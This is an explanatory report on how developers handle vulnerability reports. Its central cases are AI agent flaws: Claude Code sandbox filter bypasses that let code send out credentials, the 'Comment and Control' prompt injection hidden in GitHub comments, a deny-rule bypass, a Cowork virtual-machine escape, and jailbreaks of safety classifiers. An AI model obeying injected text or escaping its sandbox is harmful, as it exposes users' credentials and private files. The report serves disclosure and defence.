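Delay matters more when the flaw is known and unfixed. HackerOne suggests that developers stop counting new reports as duplicates of an unresolved one after 90 days if the flaw is critical, 180 if it is high-severity and 365 otherwise. A later finder could then receive a full or partial reward. HackerOne wrote this for earlier outside reports, so applying it to internal tickets extends the suggestion, but the reason is the same. Under those limits, Larkfield's 119-day-old ticket would no longer make Ines's report a duplicate if the flaw were critical, but it still would if the flaw were high-severity.

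Developers often label a report "duplicate" when they have accepted the risk and decided not to fix the flaw, which wrongly suggests that a fix is coming. HackerOne usually labels such reports "Informative" and treats the decision not to fix a flaw as separate from the flaw's severity. Larkfield may have sound reasons to accept a risk, but under Project Zero's policy, saying that it won't fix the flaw would end the embargo.

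### When the example still works after the fix

If Ines's report and the November ticket describe the same flaw, and Larkfield has fully fixed it, her example should stop working. Suppose Larkfield releases version 3.2 on 10 April and says it fixes the flaw in the November ticket. On 12 April Ines confirms that she is running 3.2, repeats her test and sees the settings file turn off the check again. Either her report describes a different flaw or the fix was incomplete.

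Both possibilities warrant a new report. HackerOne asks finders to submit a bypass or a returning flaw as a new report that refers to the old one. Under HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, a finder who gets around the fix for a resolved report should also receive a new reward. That rule does not strictly apply to Ines, because Larkfield closed her report as a duplicate and not as resolved, but its purpose does. Bugcrowd likewise treats places that a general fix missed as new findings.

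The deadline depends on which explanation is correct. Suppose Ines follows the Zero Day Initiative's periods. If the two issues were different, Larkfield has never repaired the flaw she reported on 1 March, and it is reasonable to keep the original 120-day deadline of 29 June. If the fix was incomplete, a shorter period would begin with her new report on 12 April and end on 12 May, 11 June or 11 July, depending on how dangerous the flaw is. Larkfield would then have 48 fewer days than under the original deadline in the most urgent case, and 12 more in the least urgent.

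Ines may be unable to tell from outside whether the fix was incomplete or the flaw is a separate one, so her new report should mention both possibilities and ask Larkfield for the root cause of the internal issue. Users also need to know, because an incomplete fix makes the existing advisory wrong, while a separate flaw leaves it correct but needs its own advisory.

Fixes fail or are reversed often enough to justify the extra test. Barlow reports that on average 3% of submissions to Intigriti's programmes, and as many as 8% in some cases, concerned flaws that had reappeared after a supposed fix. These figures are a rough guide, because Intigriti used an AI model to match the reports and promotes its own retesting service.

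If Ines's example stops working in version 3.2, that is consistent with Larkfield's account but doesn't prove it, because the engineers could have added her case to the fix after reading her report. A retest can reveal a wrong label or a bad fix, but not what the ticket contained in November.

### Why developers keep tickets private

Larkfield could remove most of the doubt by showing Ines the ticket, but it has reasons not to. The ticket may include source code, customers' names or details of related unfixed flaws. If another outsider contributed to it, sharing the text could break a promise to that person. HackerOne lets developers provide a written statement, an approved summary or a redacted screenshot instead. For duplicates of outside reports, HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* lets the developer add the second finder to the original report, where she can read the discussion.

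In 2022, a HackerOne employee took finders' reports and submitted them to the affected companies himself to collect bounties, according to ITPro's *HackerOne employee fired for using position to steal bug bounties*. A customer raised concerns after noticing that one submission closely resembled an earlier report. The case is a good reason to restrict access to reports, and it explains why a finder might distrust an unexplained match.

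Some reasons serve the developer more than its users. A ticket proving that Larkfield knew about the flaw first also shows that the company left it unfixed for 119 days, which could embarrass the company or matter in a lawsuit.

Secrecy makes it difficult to appeal a duplicate ruling. Cantina, a platform for security competitions and bounties, never shows finders the original report. Rao, in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*, says an appeal needs new proof, such as a different root cause or attack path, so Ines would have to show how her report differs from one she isn't allowed to read. The same imbalance in access to information affects the dispute over the sandbox in Claude Code.

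Platforms can let developers share information about known issues before anyone files a report. Bugcrowd's *Enabling and Sharing Known Issues* explains how developers can show finders the number of known issues for each target, sorted by type. The feature is off by default and counts submissions to the platform, so it may miss flaws that staff recorded elsewhere. Intigriti suggests that developers give its triage team a list of known vulnerabilities in advance. If Larkfield had shared such a list in November, someone outside the company could confirm that the issue was on it before Ines reported it.

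### Ways to check the developer's claim

Larkfield could support its claim in five ways, which differ in how much Ines must trust the company.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket number and date | The developer says it recorded an issue before the report | Whether the ticket describes the same flaw, and whether someone edited it later |
| Public code change | What the engineers repaired, and when the public could see it | When the developer first knew, and anything in private code |
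| Retest after the fix | That the label or the fix was wrong, if the example still works | What the ticket said earlier, if the example fails |
| Outside adjudication | Whether a person who has read both documents thinks they match | Whether the adjudicator is independent and the ticket is authentic |
| Hash commitment | That a particular text existed by a certain time and has not changed | Whether the text is accurate and describes the same flaw |

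A date is easy to provide but proves little without a description. HackerOne's better example includes the ticket number, the date and a short explanation of how both findings exploit the same weakness and why one fix resolves both. Even a one-sentence explanation like this would help Ines more than a screenshot of the ticket with everything but the date blacked out, because she could compare the stated cause with her own analysis and design a retest around it.

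A public code change is more informative. If the change appeared before 1 March and clearly blocks her example, Ines has little left to dispute. But engineers can set a commit's date, so she should rely on the date an outside service first displayed the commit. Most hosted AI products have no public code to inspect, though.

Outside adjudication suits cases where Larkfield can't share the ticket with Ines but could show it to someone else. GitLab, a software company that runs its bounty on HackerOne, sends disputes to HackerOne's mediation service, according to GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*. Some finders may doubt HackerOne's neutrality because its customers are the developers. Microsoft allows one request for another review within 30 days, but its own staff make the final decision. A proposed adjudication panel for AI flaws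 could offer more independence.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash commitment lets a developer commit to the exact wording of a private document without revealing it. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. A standard one, SHA3-512, produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code or to create two different files with the same code.

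Larkfield could use one as follows:

1. On 2 November 2026, staff write a description m of the flaw, with the affected version, root cause and a minimal demonstration.
2. They generate a long random number r and join it to the description.
3. They calculate c = H(r ‖ m), where H is SHA-3-512 and ‖ means joining the two pieces.
4. They publish c that day somewhere they can't alter or backdate, such as an independent timestamping service.
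5. When Ines reports her flaw on 1 March, Larkfield replies that it is a duplicate and points her to c.
6. Once disclosure is safe, Larkfield gives her r and m. She calculates the hash herself and checks that it equals c.
7. She compares m with her report and asks whether one fix would have stopped both.

Without the random number r, an attacker could hash thousands of likely descriptions and look for a match, because descriptions of flaws can be short and predictable. Larkfield must keep r secret until the reveal and must not lose it, since nobody could verify the commitment without it.

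Anthropic already publishes commitments of this kind for flaws its models find in other people's open-source software. Its ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, each with a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, an entry shows only the hash and a commitment date. After Anthropic sends the report, the entry also shows its status, severity assessments and discovery date. Anthropic reveals the project, the type of bug and its own identifier for the finding when the disclosure window closes. If it withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay in the ledger.

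Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and acknowledges that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. If an entry is dated 31 October but an outsider first saved a copy of it on 2 November, the copy proves that the commitment existed by 2 November. Only Anthropic's records support the earlier date.

Even a reliable date would prove only that somebody had the text by then. It wouldn't show that Larkfield's staff found the flaw themselves, that the description was correct or that anyone had started a repair. Ines and Larkfield could read the revealed text and still disagree about whether the two flaws were the same, so they might need an adjudicator as well.

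A dishonest developer could also commit to hundreds of vague descriptions and reveal whichever one best fits a new report. Each description should therefore be specific enough for an engineer to reproduce the flaw. Keeping every entry visible, as Anthropic does with withdrawn ones, also helps because outsiders can see how many commitments the developer never opened.

Using such a ledger to settle internal duplicates would extend Anthropic's approach from flaws in other people's software to flaws in Larkfield's own. Even without details, a public list of those flaws would show customers and attackers roughly how many unfixed problems the company knew about.

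Larkfield could hide how many tickets it files by combining each day's tickets into one hash. With two tickets a and b, each containing its own random number, it would publish H(H(a) ‖ H(b)). To prove that a was included, it would give Ines a and H(b), and she could recalculate the published hash without learning what b contains. Larger batches work the same way. But hiding the number also makes it easier to file hundreds of vague tickets unnoticed. An auditor who could count the tickets without publishing the total would reduce that risk, but Ines would have to trust the auditor too.

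## AI agent reports that developers called duplicate, known or informative

A developer can sometimes show that it knew about a flaw first without revealing a private ticket. On 3 April 2026, Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of an internal finding and later pointed to a public code change from a week before the report. Guan accepts that Anthropic fixed the flaw first but objects that it didn't tell users.

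### Two flaws in one sandbox

Claude Code can run commands inside a sandbox, which limits the files and servers they can reach. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, all outgoing traffic passes through a filter on the user's computer, which blocks connections to any server the user hasn't approved. The filter matters most after a prompt injection, when an attacker has tricked the agent into running harmful code. It should stop that code from sending the user's passwords to the attacker.

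Guan reported two flaws in this filter. The earlier report, from November 2025, concerned empty lists of approved servers. Anthropic's documentation said that an empty list meant no network access, but the software applied no restrictions. The GitHub user bendrucker had raised the problem there three days before Guan's report, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) credits bendrucker with reporting it. Anthropic fixed sandbox-runtime, the library that contains the filter, three days after Guan's report and released a corrected version of Claude Code two days later.

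The flaw he reported in April 2026 was that the filter and the operating system could read the same hostname (the name that identifies a server) differently. The filter would then approve a connection to a permitted site while the computer connected to another one. The flaw affected users who had used a wildcard to approve every address under a domain. An attacker also needed to run code inside the sandbox, which a prompt injection could achieve. That code could then send out anything the sandbox could reach, including cloud and GitHub credentials, as Lyons reported in *Even Claude agrees* (2026).

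| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | The sandbox becomes generally available, already containing the hostname flaw, according to Guan |
| 27 March 2026 | Anthropic publishes the repair in the library's source code |
| 31 March | Anthropic releases Claude Code 2.1.88, which it says contains the repair |
| 3 April | Guan reports the flaw through HackerOne |
| 4 April | Guan learns that his report duplicates an internal one |
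| 7 April | Guan learns that Anthropic has made no decision about a CVE ID |
| 20 May | Guan publishes his account |

Guan says the flaw lasted until version 2.1.90, while Anthropic says 2.1.88 fixed it. Both accounts may be compatible, because a finder who tests only some versions can learn that the flaw was gone by a certain release without knowing whether an earlier one removed it. Guan also told Lyons that he doesn't dispute Anthropic's timeline, so 2.1.88 is more likely to be correct. Anyone who still has versions 2.1.88 and 2.1.89 could settle the question by testing them.

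The difference adds only days to an exposure of more than five months, but it matters to anyone who stayed on 2.1.88. An advisory would normally have named the first fixed version. The release notes for 2.1.90 do not clearly identify a sandbox fix either, according to Penligent, a security vendor.

### How far Anthropic's answer goes

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the flaw before receiving Guan's report. A spokesperson told Lyons that "anyone can view" the change. Outsiders can compare the fix with Guan's example, which a private ticket would not allow.

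The duplicate label therefore looks accurate, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to pay a bounty. Even Microsoft, which pays for some flaws its staff already know about, would have rejected a report that arrived three days after the fix. Anthropic also released the fix only four days after it appeared in the public source code.

But publishing the code did little to inform users. They could have learned about the flaw from the commit only if they knew that Claude Code relied on sandbox-runtime, followed changes to that library and recognised one of them as a security fix. Attackers have more reason to do that work, which is why Project Zero treats a public patch as equivalent to disclosure. Between the release on 31 March and Guan's account on 20 May, anyone who studied the code could learn more about the flaw than a customer who read the release notes.

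Anthropic fixed the hostname flaw without announcing it, although it didn't keep the fix secret. Lyons and SecurityWeek both reported that Anthropic had issued no CVE ID for the flaw and had not mentioned it in the release notes. Guan also said there was no advisory. It is unclear whether Anthropic has issued an ID or advisory since.

Automatic updates only partly weaken the case for an advisory. Many users would have received the fix without doing anything, but they couldn't learn from the update whether code in the sandbox had already sent out their credentials. Guan advised anyone who had used a wildcard list on a computer holding credentials to treat the whole period as "a potential exfiltration event". He showed that a leak was possible but did not present evidence that one had happened. Replacing every password might therefore be excessive for some users, but they needed to know about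 the flaw to decide.

Guan told Lyons that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users with a broken sandbox believe they are protected. That is too strong as a general rule, since a filter with one gap still stops code that doesn't exploit it, and the hostname flaw did not affect everyone who used the sandbox. The argument is more convincing for users who let the agent work near valuable credentials only because they trusted the filter. They needed to know that the filter had failed as much as they needed the repair.

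### Why the settings flaw had a CVE ID that users could miss

The settings flaw received CVE-2025-66479, but the record covers the sandbox-runtime library and doesn't name Claude Code as a separate product. Guan asked for another CVE ID for Claude Code. Anthropic refused, saying the root cause was in the library.

Anthropic was right that one flaw in shared code gets one CVE ID, however many products contain the code. Guan offered a counterexample from December 2025, when React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and Next.js, which is built on it, each had an ID for the same flaw. But the CVE list now marks the Next.js ID as rejected because it duplicated React's.

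Guan had a better argument about notice. The CVE rules recommend that a product's advisory cite the library's ID, and Anthropic could have published such an advisory for Claude Code without requesting a new one. Instead, the release note for version 2.0.55 described a correction to "proxy DNS resolution" without indicating that the network restriction had been off. Guan told SecurityWeek that a team using the affected setting between 20 October and 26 November had no way to know at the time that the restriction was off, and received no notice afterwards.

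The existing record may not have reached such a team. A scanner that lists Claude Code by name, without listing the libraries inside it, would find no match. Guan said the record also had a severity score of 1.8 out of 10, low enough for many companies to put it at the bottom of their queue. He thought the score was too low for users who had relied on the documented setting.

The two flaws are separate. Fixing how the filter treated an empty list would not have changed how it read hostnames, so the hostname flaw is not evidence that Anthropic's November repair was incomplete.

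### Which CVE expectations were binding

Version 4.1.0 of the CVE Program's rules for CNAs was in force throughout both episodes. Anthropic did not become a CNA until 28 July 2026, according to Callahan, so the rules did not require it to assign CVE IDs before then. It could ask GitHub for an ID, and GitHub assigned IDs to several Claude Code flaws before that date.

| Expectation | Force under the rules | What happened |
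|---|---|---|
| Use one ID for a flaw in shared code | Binding on CNAs | The settings flaw has one ID, for the library |
| Cite the library's ID in the product's advisory | Recommended | Claude Code had no advisory for the settings flaw |
| Disclose a flaw and assign an ID if others must act or assess a risk | Recommended to CNAs | The hostname flaw had no ID when Guan published |
| Publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing an ID | Binding on CNAs | This did not arise for the hostname flaw, which had no ID to disclose |

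Anthropic therefore broke no binding CVE rule by leaving the hostname flaw without an ID. Under the recommendation, however, assigning one would have been good practice, because Anthropic agreed that the flaw was a vulnerability and customers who had used wildcard lists needed to assess whether they had lost data.

Guan could have asked another CNA or MITRE for a CVE ID, but that would not have given him the developer advisory he also wanted. He told Lyons that it can be reasonable for a developer to issue CVE IDs or not to, "but the advisory is a must". No CVE rule required a developer outside the programme to write an advisory.

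Anthropic also has a written set of principles for disclosing flaws that its models find in other people's software. Anthropic says these principles generally don't cover reports that outside researchers send to the company, so they don't settle this dispute.

If the same dispute arose today, Anthropic would be the CNA and Guan could appeal a refusal, but disclosure would still only be recommended.

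### Sandbox flaws that Anthropic did announce

Lyons wrote that when AI developers fix flaws, they usually do so silently. Anthropic's record on this one sandbox is more mixed.

| Flaw | Published | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list of approved servers (CVE-2025-66479) | December 2025 | CVE record for the library only |
| Code in the sandbox could plant commands that ran outside it after a restart (CVE-2026-25725) | 6 February 2026 | CVE record and advisory for Claude Code |
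| Code could write files outside the sandbox (CVE-2026-39861) | 21 April 2026 | CVE record and advisory for Claude Code |
| Filter and operating system read a hostname differently | 20 May 2026, by Guan | No CVE record or advisory at that date |
| Confusion over project folders let code escape (CVE-2026-55607) | 29 June 2026 | CVE record for Claude Code |

The February details come from OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), and the June details from Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026). Both list GitHub as the CNA. The advisory of 21 April appeared between the closure of Guan's report and his publication. In the advisory, as GitLab reproduces it, Anthropic thanks a HackerOne user called philts, says that users on standard automatic updates already have the fix, and advises everyone else to update. Automatic updates therefore did not stop Anthropic from publishing an advisory, and it could have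 issued a similar one about hostnames.

One possible explanation is that Anthropic wrote Claude Code advisories only for flaws in Claude Code's own files. It repaired both the settings flaw and the hostname flaw in the sandbox-runtime library, while the other three records list Claude Code itself. This would fit Anthropic's answer to Guan in 2025, but it would not explain why the library had a CVE record for the settings flaw and not for the hostname flaw.

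Outsiders reported the settings flaw before the repair, whereas Anthropic says its own team found the hostname flaw. Anthropic may write advisories mainly in response to outside reports, which would explain why it handled the two differently. OpenAI's policy on CVE IDs explicitly makes a similar distinction. But this is an inference from one pair of flaws, and severity, staff workload or an oversight could also explain the difference.

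### Comment and Control

Guan and other researchers had also found a prompt injection attack that they called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek reports that it worked against three tools that developers use with code on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. An attacker could hide instructions in a comment, the description of a problem or the title of a proposed code change. The AI agent would read this text as part of its task and could then follow the instructions.

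The finders had to deal with three developers because each company controlled its own product. GitHub first answered that the issue was known. A finder cannot tell from that answer alone whether a fix is ready, planned or ruled out.

Google and GitHub, unlike Anthropic at that time, were CNAs, so the recommendation to disclose a flaw when others need to act or assess a risk applied to them directly. They could still have argued that the attack was an example of a general weakness in language models, not a vulnerability in their products. A developer that answers "known" doesn't make that argument, because it concedes that there is an issue without saying what kind.

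The Register, which published Lyons's article, had earlier said in a headline that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft (GitHub's owner) had not warned users. Guan told Lyons that developers may reward a researcher and patch the software without users ever hearing of the flaw. A bounty can make this more likely by giving the finder a reason to accept a private settlement. Payment is therefore weak evidence that a developer has handled a report well.

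### Claude Code's deny rules

Adversa, an AI security company, reported a way to bypass Claude Code's deny rules, which users set to forbid particular actions by the agent. Anthropic reportedly already had an internal ticket for the problem.

Such a ticket would be weaker evidence than the public repair in the hostname case, because it would not show that users had received a fix. If the flaw was still open when Adversa wrote, the ticket would strengthen the case for notifying users. People may give the agent more freedom elsewhere because they have set a deny rule. If the developer knows the rule can fail, telling users would change that decision and let them act before a repair exists, for example by removing sensitive files from the computer.

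### Claude Cowork

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI described a flaw in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on a user's computer. On a Mac, Cowork runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that should keep the agent away from the rest of the real one. The agent could escape and read sensitive files, including cloud credentials and the keys people use to log in to other machines, according to the OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026).

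Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", a label that usually means the developer plans no fix. Yet according to the OECD entry, Anthropic addressed the issue, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, writes that Anthropic partially mitigated it. Fadilpašić's description is safer to rely on, because the OECD entry is an AI-generated summary that the OECD does not present as its official view. The entry's figure of around 500,000 exposed users calls for the same caution. Even if the figure is right, it counts people whose files the agent could have reached rather than people who lost data.

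A partial mitigation is hard to reconcile with the label, because Anthropic had little reason to change behaviour it considered acceptable. If the behaviour was worth changing, users needed to know which part of the risk remained. There may be a consistent explanation, for example that Anthropic decided to keep the basic design while closing the easiest route out. Users would need that explanation to decide whether to keep credentials on the same Mac.

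### How much seven reports can show

These cases include seven reports, counting Comment and Control as three. Five went to Anthropic, one to Google, one to GitHub and none to OpenAI. Guan was involved in five of the seven. The reports are therefore better evidence about one researcher's dealings with one company than about AI developers in general.

Finders also decide which disputes become public. A researcher who receives credit, a payment and a clear advisory has little to complain about, so journalists have little to report. For example, the flaw that philts reported resulted in an advisory with a thank-you line. A collection of news stories will contain too few such cases, so nobody can use it to estimate how often developers misuse the duplicate label or fix flaws silently.

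The finders' accounts may also be selective. Adversa sells AI security services and benefits from attention to weaknesses in AI agents, and Guan gains professional recognition from his findings. Developers also have reasons to leave things out. In the reply that SecurityWeek published, Anthropic explained when it fixed the hostname flaw but not why the release notes omitted it.

The hostname case alone shows that a report can be correctly labelled a duplicate while users remain uninformed about the flaw. Anthropic and Guan agree that the flaw was real and that Anthropic fixed it before he reported it. The Cowork case supports the narrower claim that a report labelled "Informative" can concern something the developer considers worth changing.

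Developers and bounty platforms hold the figures needed to find out how common this is. For each year, a developer could publish how many valid reports it closed as internal duplicates, how many of the underlying flaws it had already fixed, and how many of those fixes had an advisory. The totals would reveal no technical details and would include reports from finders who never complained.

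## Deciding whether a model flaw is the same and whether it is fixed

Anthropic said it had repaired the hostname flaw first, and outsiders could check this because the repair was in public code. Repairing a flaw in a model or its safeguards rarely leaves such evidence, because there may be no single line of code to correct. The developer may instead train a filter on new examples and test whether a jailbreak still works. This makes it harder to judge whether two reports describe the same flaw and whether a fix has removed it.

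Test results can also change without a repair, because language models' output is usually partly random and developers can change hosted models without notice. One model name can cover more than one version. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, but its coding agent, Codex, still used the July versions. A finder who retested a jailbreak on the August version would have learned little about whether it still worked in Codex.

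A single jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one that worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with almost the same wording on each. Where companies train their own models, a fix by one does not protect customers of the others.

### Four ways to count

Suppose Larkfield runs a filter that should stop its model from writing software that steals passwords. On 10 January 2027, a finder called Tomas reports that he got such software past the filter by disguising his request. On 1 March, Ines reports that she got the same kind of software using an unrelated disguise. Whether her report is a duplicate depends on what Larkfield counts as one flaw.

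| What Larkfield counts | How the reports compare | Ines's report | Weakness of this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs | The wording differs | New | Changing one word creates another flaw |
| Techniques | The disguises differ | New | People can disagree about where one technique ends |
| Safeguards defeated | Both got past the same filter | Duplicate | Almost anything that gets past the filter is the same flaw |
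| Harmful results | Both produced password-stealing software | Duplicate | Two separate gaps look like one |

If Ines had used Tomas's disguise to get a different harmful program, her report would have been a duplicate if flaws were counted by technique, but new if they were counted by result.

Organisations that catalogue jailbreaks tend to give each technique a single entry. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) uses one number for a jailbreak that an attacker could set up in two ways. A single record from 0DIN (2026), a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, covers one jailbreak on eight models from five developers.

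Bounties vary more. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) came close to counting by result. It offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its test questions on biological and chemical safety. A later prompt, even an entirely different one, could earn only a smaller, discretionary award. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each "novel, universal jailbreak", a general technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. This seems to count by technique, but the programme's public description doesn't explain what makes a technique novel.

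AVID, a public database of AI failures, avoids part of the problem by keeping reports of single occurrences separate from records of recurring failures, which it calls vulnerabilities. Under this system, Tomas and Ines would each have a report even if Larkfield linked both to one vulnerability. Larkfield could then credit Ines for her evidence without claiming that its filter had two flaws.

For ordinary software, triage staff ask whether one repair would remove both problems, a question none of the four methods addresses. An engineer can often answer it by reading the code, but Larkfield has to test its filter. It could save a copy of the improved filter it had prepared after Tomas's report, before anyone trained it on Ines's examples, and try her prompts on that copy. If the filter stops them, her report is a duplicate, but if they still work, she has found something the planned fix would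 have missed. Ines would have to trust Larkfield's account of the test unless an outsider ran it.

### How broad counting makes every jailbreak known

A developer that counts flaws by safeguard could record in a single internal ticket that users can sometimes fool the filter. That ticket would be accurate, and it would match nearly every jailbreak reported afterwards.

Anthropic used a more limited form of broad counting in its bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026. The company was working on a broader fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's command approval prompt, and it warned finders that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would resolve them. The warning concerned ordinary software, and the policy excludes jailbreaks, but the condition is useful because finders can check it. Once the fix is released, a finder can repeat her test, and if her example still works, the duplicate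 label was wrong. There is no such point at which anyone can check a general promise to make a model more robust.

The number of known flaws also depends heavily on how they are counted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. These amount to many new flaws if each input or combination is counted separately, but there may be no new flaws if they are counted by basic technique.

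Known jailbreaks can still work on new models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks from 0DIN's existing catalogue worked against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model during testing. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so we can't calculate success rates. 0DIN also sells a scanning service that such results help to promote. But all 11 jailbreaks were on file before Fable 5 came out, so a developer that calls a jailbreak known should say which fix will cover it and when.

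### Whether fooling a filter is a vulnerability

A developer can also concede that a jailbreak is new but deny that it is a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.6 of the CVE Program, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. An antivirus scanner that misses one new virus is an example of imperfect detection. The rule's two examples of exceptions are a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a technique whose implementation has a specific vulnerability.

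Safety classifiers fit this description well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If every successful jailbreak received a CVE ID, the catalogue would fill with entries that had no fix for users to install. Many jailbreaks also have no security impact in the CVE sense, because a model that writes something offensive has not exposed anyone's data. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (2026) similarly excludes jailbreaks, but it may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

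The case is weaker for filters that look for prompt injection. A company usually has other defences behind its antivirus scanner, but a filter may be the only defence between a stranger's text and an agent that can read the user's email. An attacker who gets past it may get private data, which is plainly a security impact. Customers may also have connected the agent to their email only because the developer advertised the filter.

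The CNA can resolve most of this disagreement by assessing the filter separately from what the agent does next. Rule 4.1.6 covers the bypass but does not exempt an agent that then breaks a security policy. The table applies this reading to four findings about Larkfield.

| Finding | Likely result under rule 4.1.6 |
|---|---|
| One disguise sometimes fools the filter | Not a vulnerability |
| The filter never examines attached files | A vulnerability, because the implementation has a specific flaw |
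| Almost any disguise fools the filter | Arguably a vulnerability, because the technique may be fundamentally ineffective |
| Text gets past the filter and the agent runs a command without approval | The CNA should assess the unapproved command separately |

The CVE Program sets no failure rate at which a technique becomes fundamentally ineffective. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a hard case in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. The safeguards were ineffective against experts using that jailbreak, but they may still have stopped most people who didn't have it, so the result does not clearly meet the exception.

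A CNA that remains unsure should still assign an ID. Under the rules, the CVE Program must also consider changing its guidance if a consensus forms around a "Vulnerability-like" issue, so the treatment of prompt injection could change. For now, rule 4.1.6 is a sound reason to refuse IDs for most jailbreaks that only produce harmful text, but a poor reason to dismiss a prompt injection that makes an agent leak data. The rule affects only the CVE ID and doesn't make a report a duplicate or lengthen the finder's embargo.

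### Measuring a fix

To test a repair to a model or filter, a finder has to compare success rates. Suppose Ines's attack succeeds in 62 of 100 trials before Larkfield updates its filter and in 3 of 100 afterwards. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a large drop, so something changed, but 3% is only an estimate of the true success rate.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of rates consistent with the result. For Ines's 3 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the true rate could be almost three times the measured 3%. The lower limit is the rate at which 3 or more successes in 100 trials would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer would.

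If none of the 100 trials had succeeded, the attack might still work. Let p be the true success rate. If the trials are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is

(1 − p)^100.

If the attack still works 1% of the time, the chance that Ines sees no successes in 100 trials is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Setting the formula equal to 2.5% and solving for the success rate gives the upper limit of the interval, 3.6%. More trials lower the limit, but never to zero.

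| Trials, all unsuccessful | Upper limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |

A low rate can still matter when an attacker has many chances. If 1,000 programmers open a project containing the hidden text, a 3% success rate means about 30 successful attacks, with an interval of 6 to 85. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can keep trying, and at 3%, 23 independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success, unless the developer notices and suspends the account.

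The choice of inputs matters as much as the number of trials. As with a software patch, Ines should test variants as well as her original example. Suppose she tries ten variants ten times each and gets three successes, all from the same variant. The overall rate is 3%, but that variant worked in 3 of 10 trials, and an attacker would use it every time. She should report results for each variant as well as the total.

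Larkfield also needs to test harmless requests. A filter that blocked everything would score zero in 100, but programmers would stop using the product or find a way to turn the filter off.

### Agreeing on a threshold in advance

Larkfield may call 3% fixed while Ines calls it a failed fix. They could avoid this argument by agreeing on a threshold before either sees the results. Suppose they choose 5%, which is an illustration, not an industry standard. They would then agree that the fix works if the whole 95% interval lies below 5%, and that it has failed if the whole interval lies above it.

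| Successes in 100 trials after the fix | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The fix passes |
| 1 to 10 | Inconclusive, so they run more trials |
| 11 or more | The fix fails, and re-disclosure begins |

Ines's three successes would be inconclusive. If the rate stayed at 3% over 500 trials (15 successes), the interval would run from about 1.7% to 4.9% and the fix would pass. They should also set the maximum number of trials beforehand, since anyone who can stop at any time can stop when the results favor them. If the trials run out without a clear result, users are safer if Larkfield treats the flaw as unfixed.

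A failed test would lead to a new private report and, if Ines followed the Zero Day Initiative's approach to faulty patches, a shorter deadline. Larkfield would also have to correct any notice that listed the flaw as fixed. The right threshold depends on the harm. A 5% attack success rate might be tolerable if the result is rude language, but not if the target is an agent that can send out a company's passwords.

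OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a prompt injection that hijacks an agent to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This threshold is a reasonable way to exclude flukes, but it would be a poor test of whether a fix worked. Ines's attack, which succeeds 62% of the time, would qualify. If a weak fix cut that rate to 40%, a new report of the same attack would fall below the threshold. OpenAI does not say that it judges fixes this way, but a finder could still have trouble getting the programme to accept a report that a fix had failed.

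### The Fable 5 repair

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic suspended both models for all users.

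The company argued that the jailbreak's result was nothing special, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities in its tests. It did not say the jailbreak was already known. It then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

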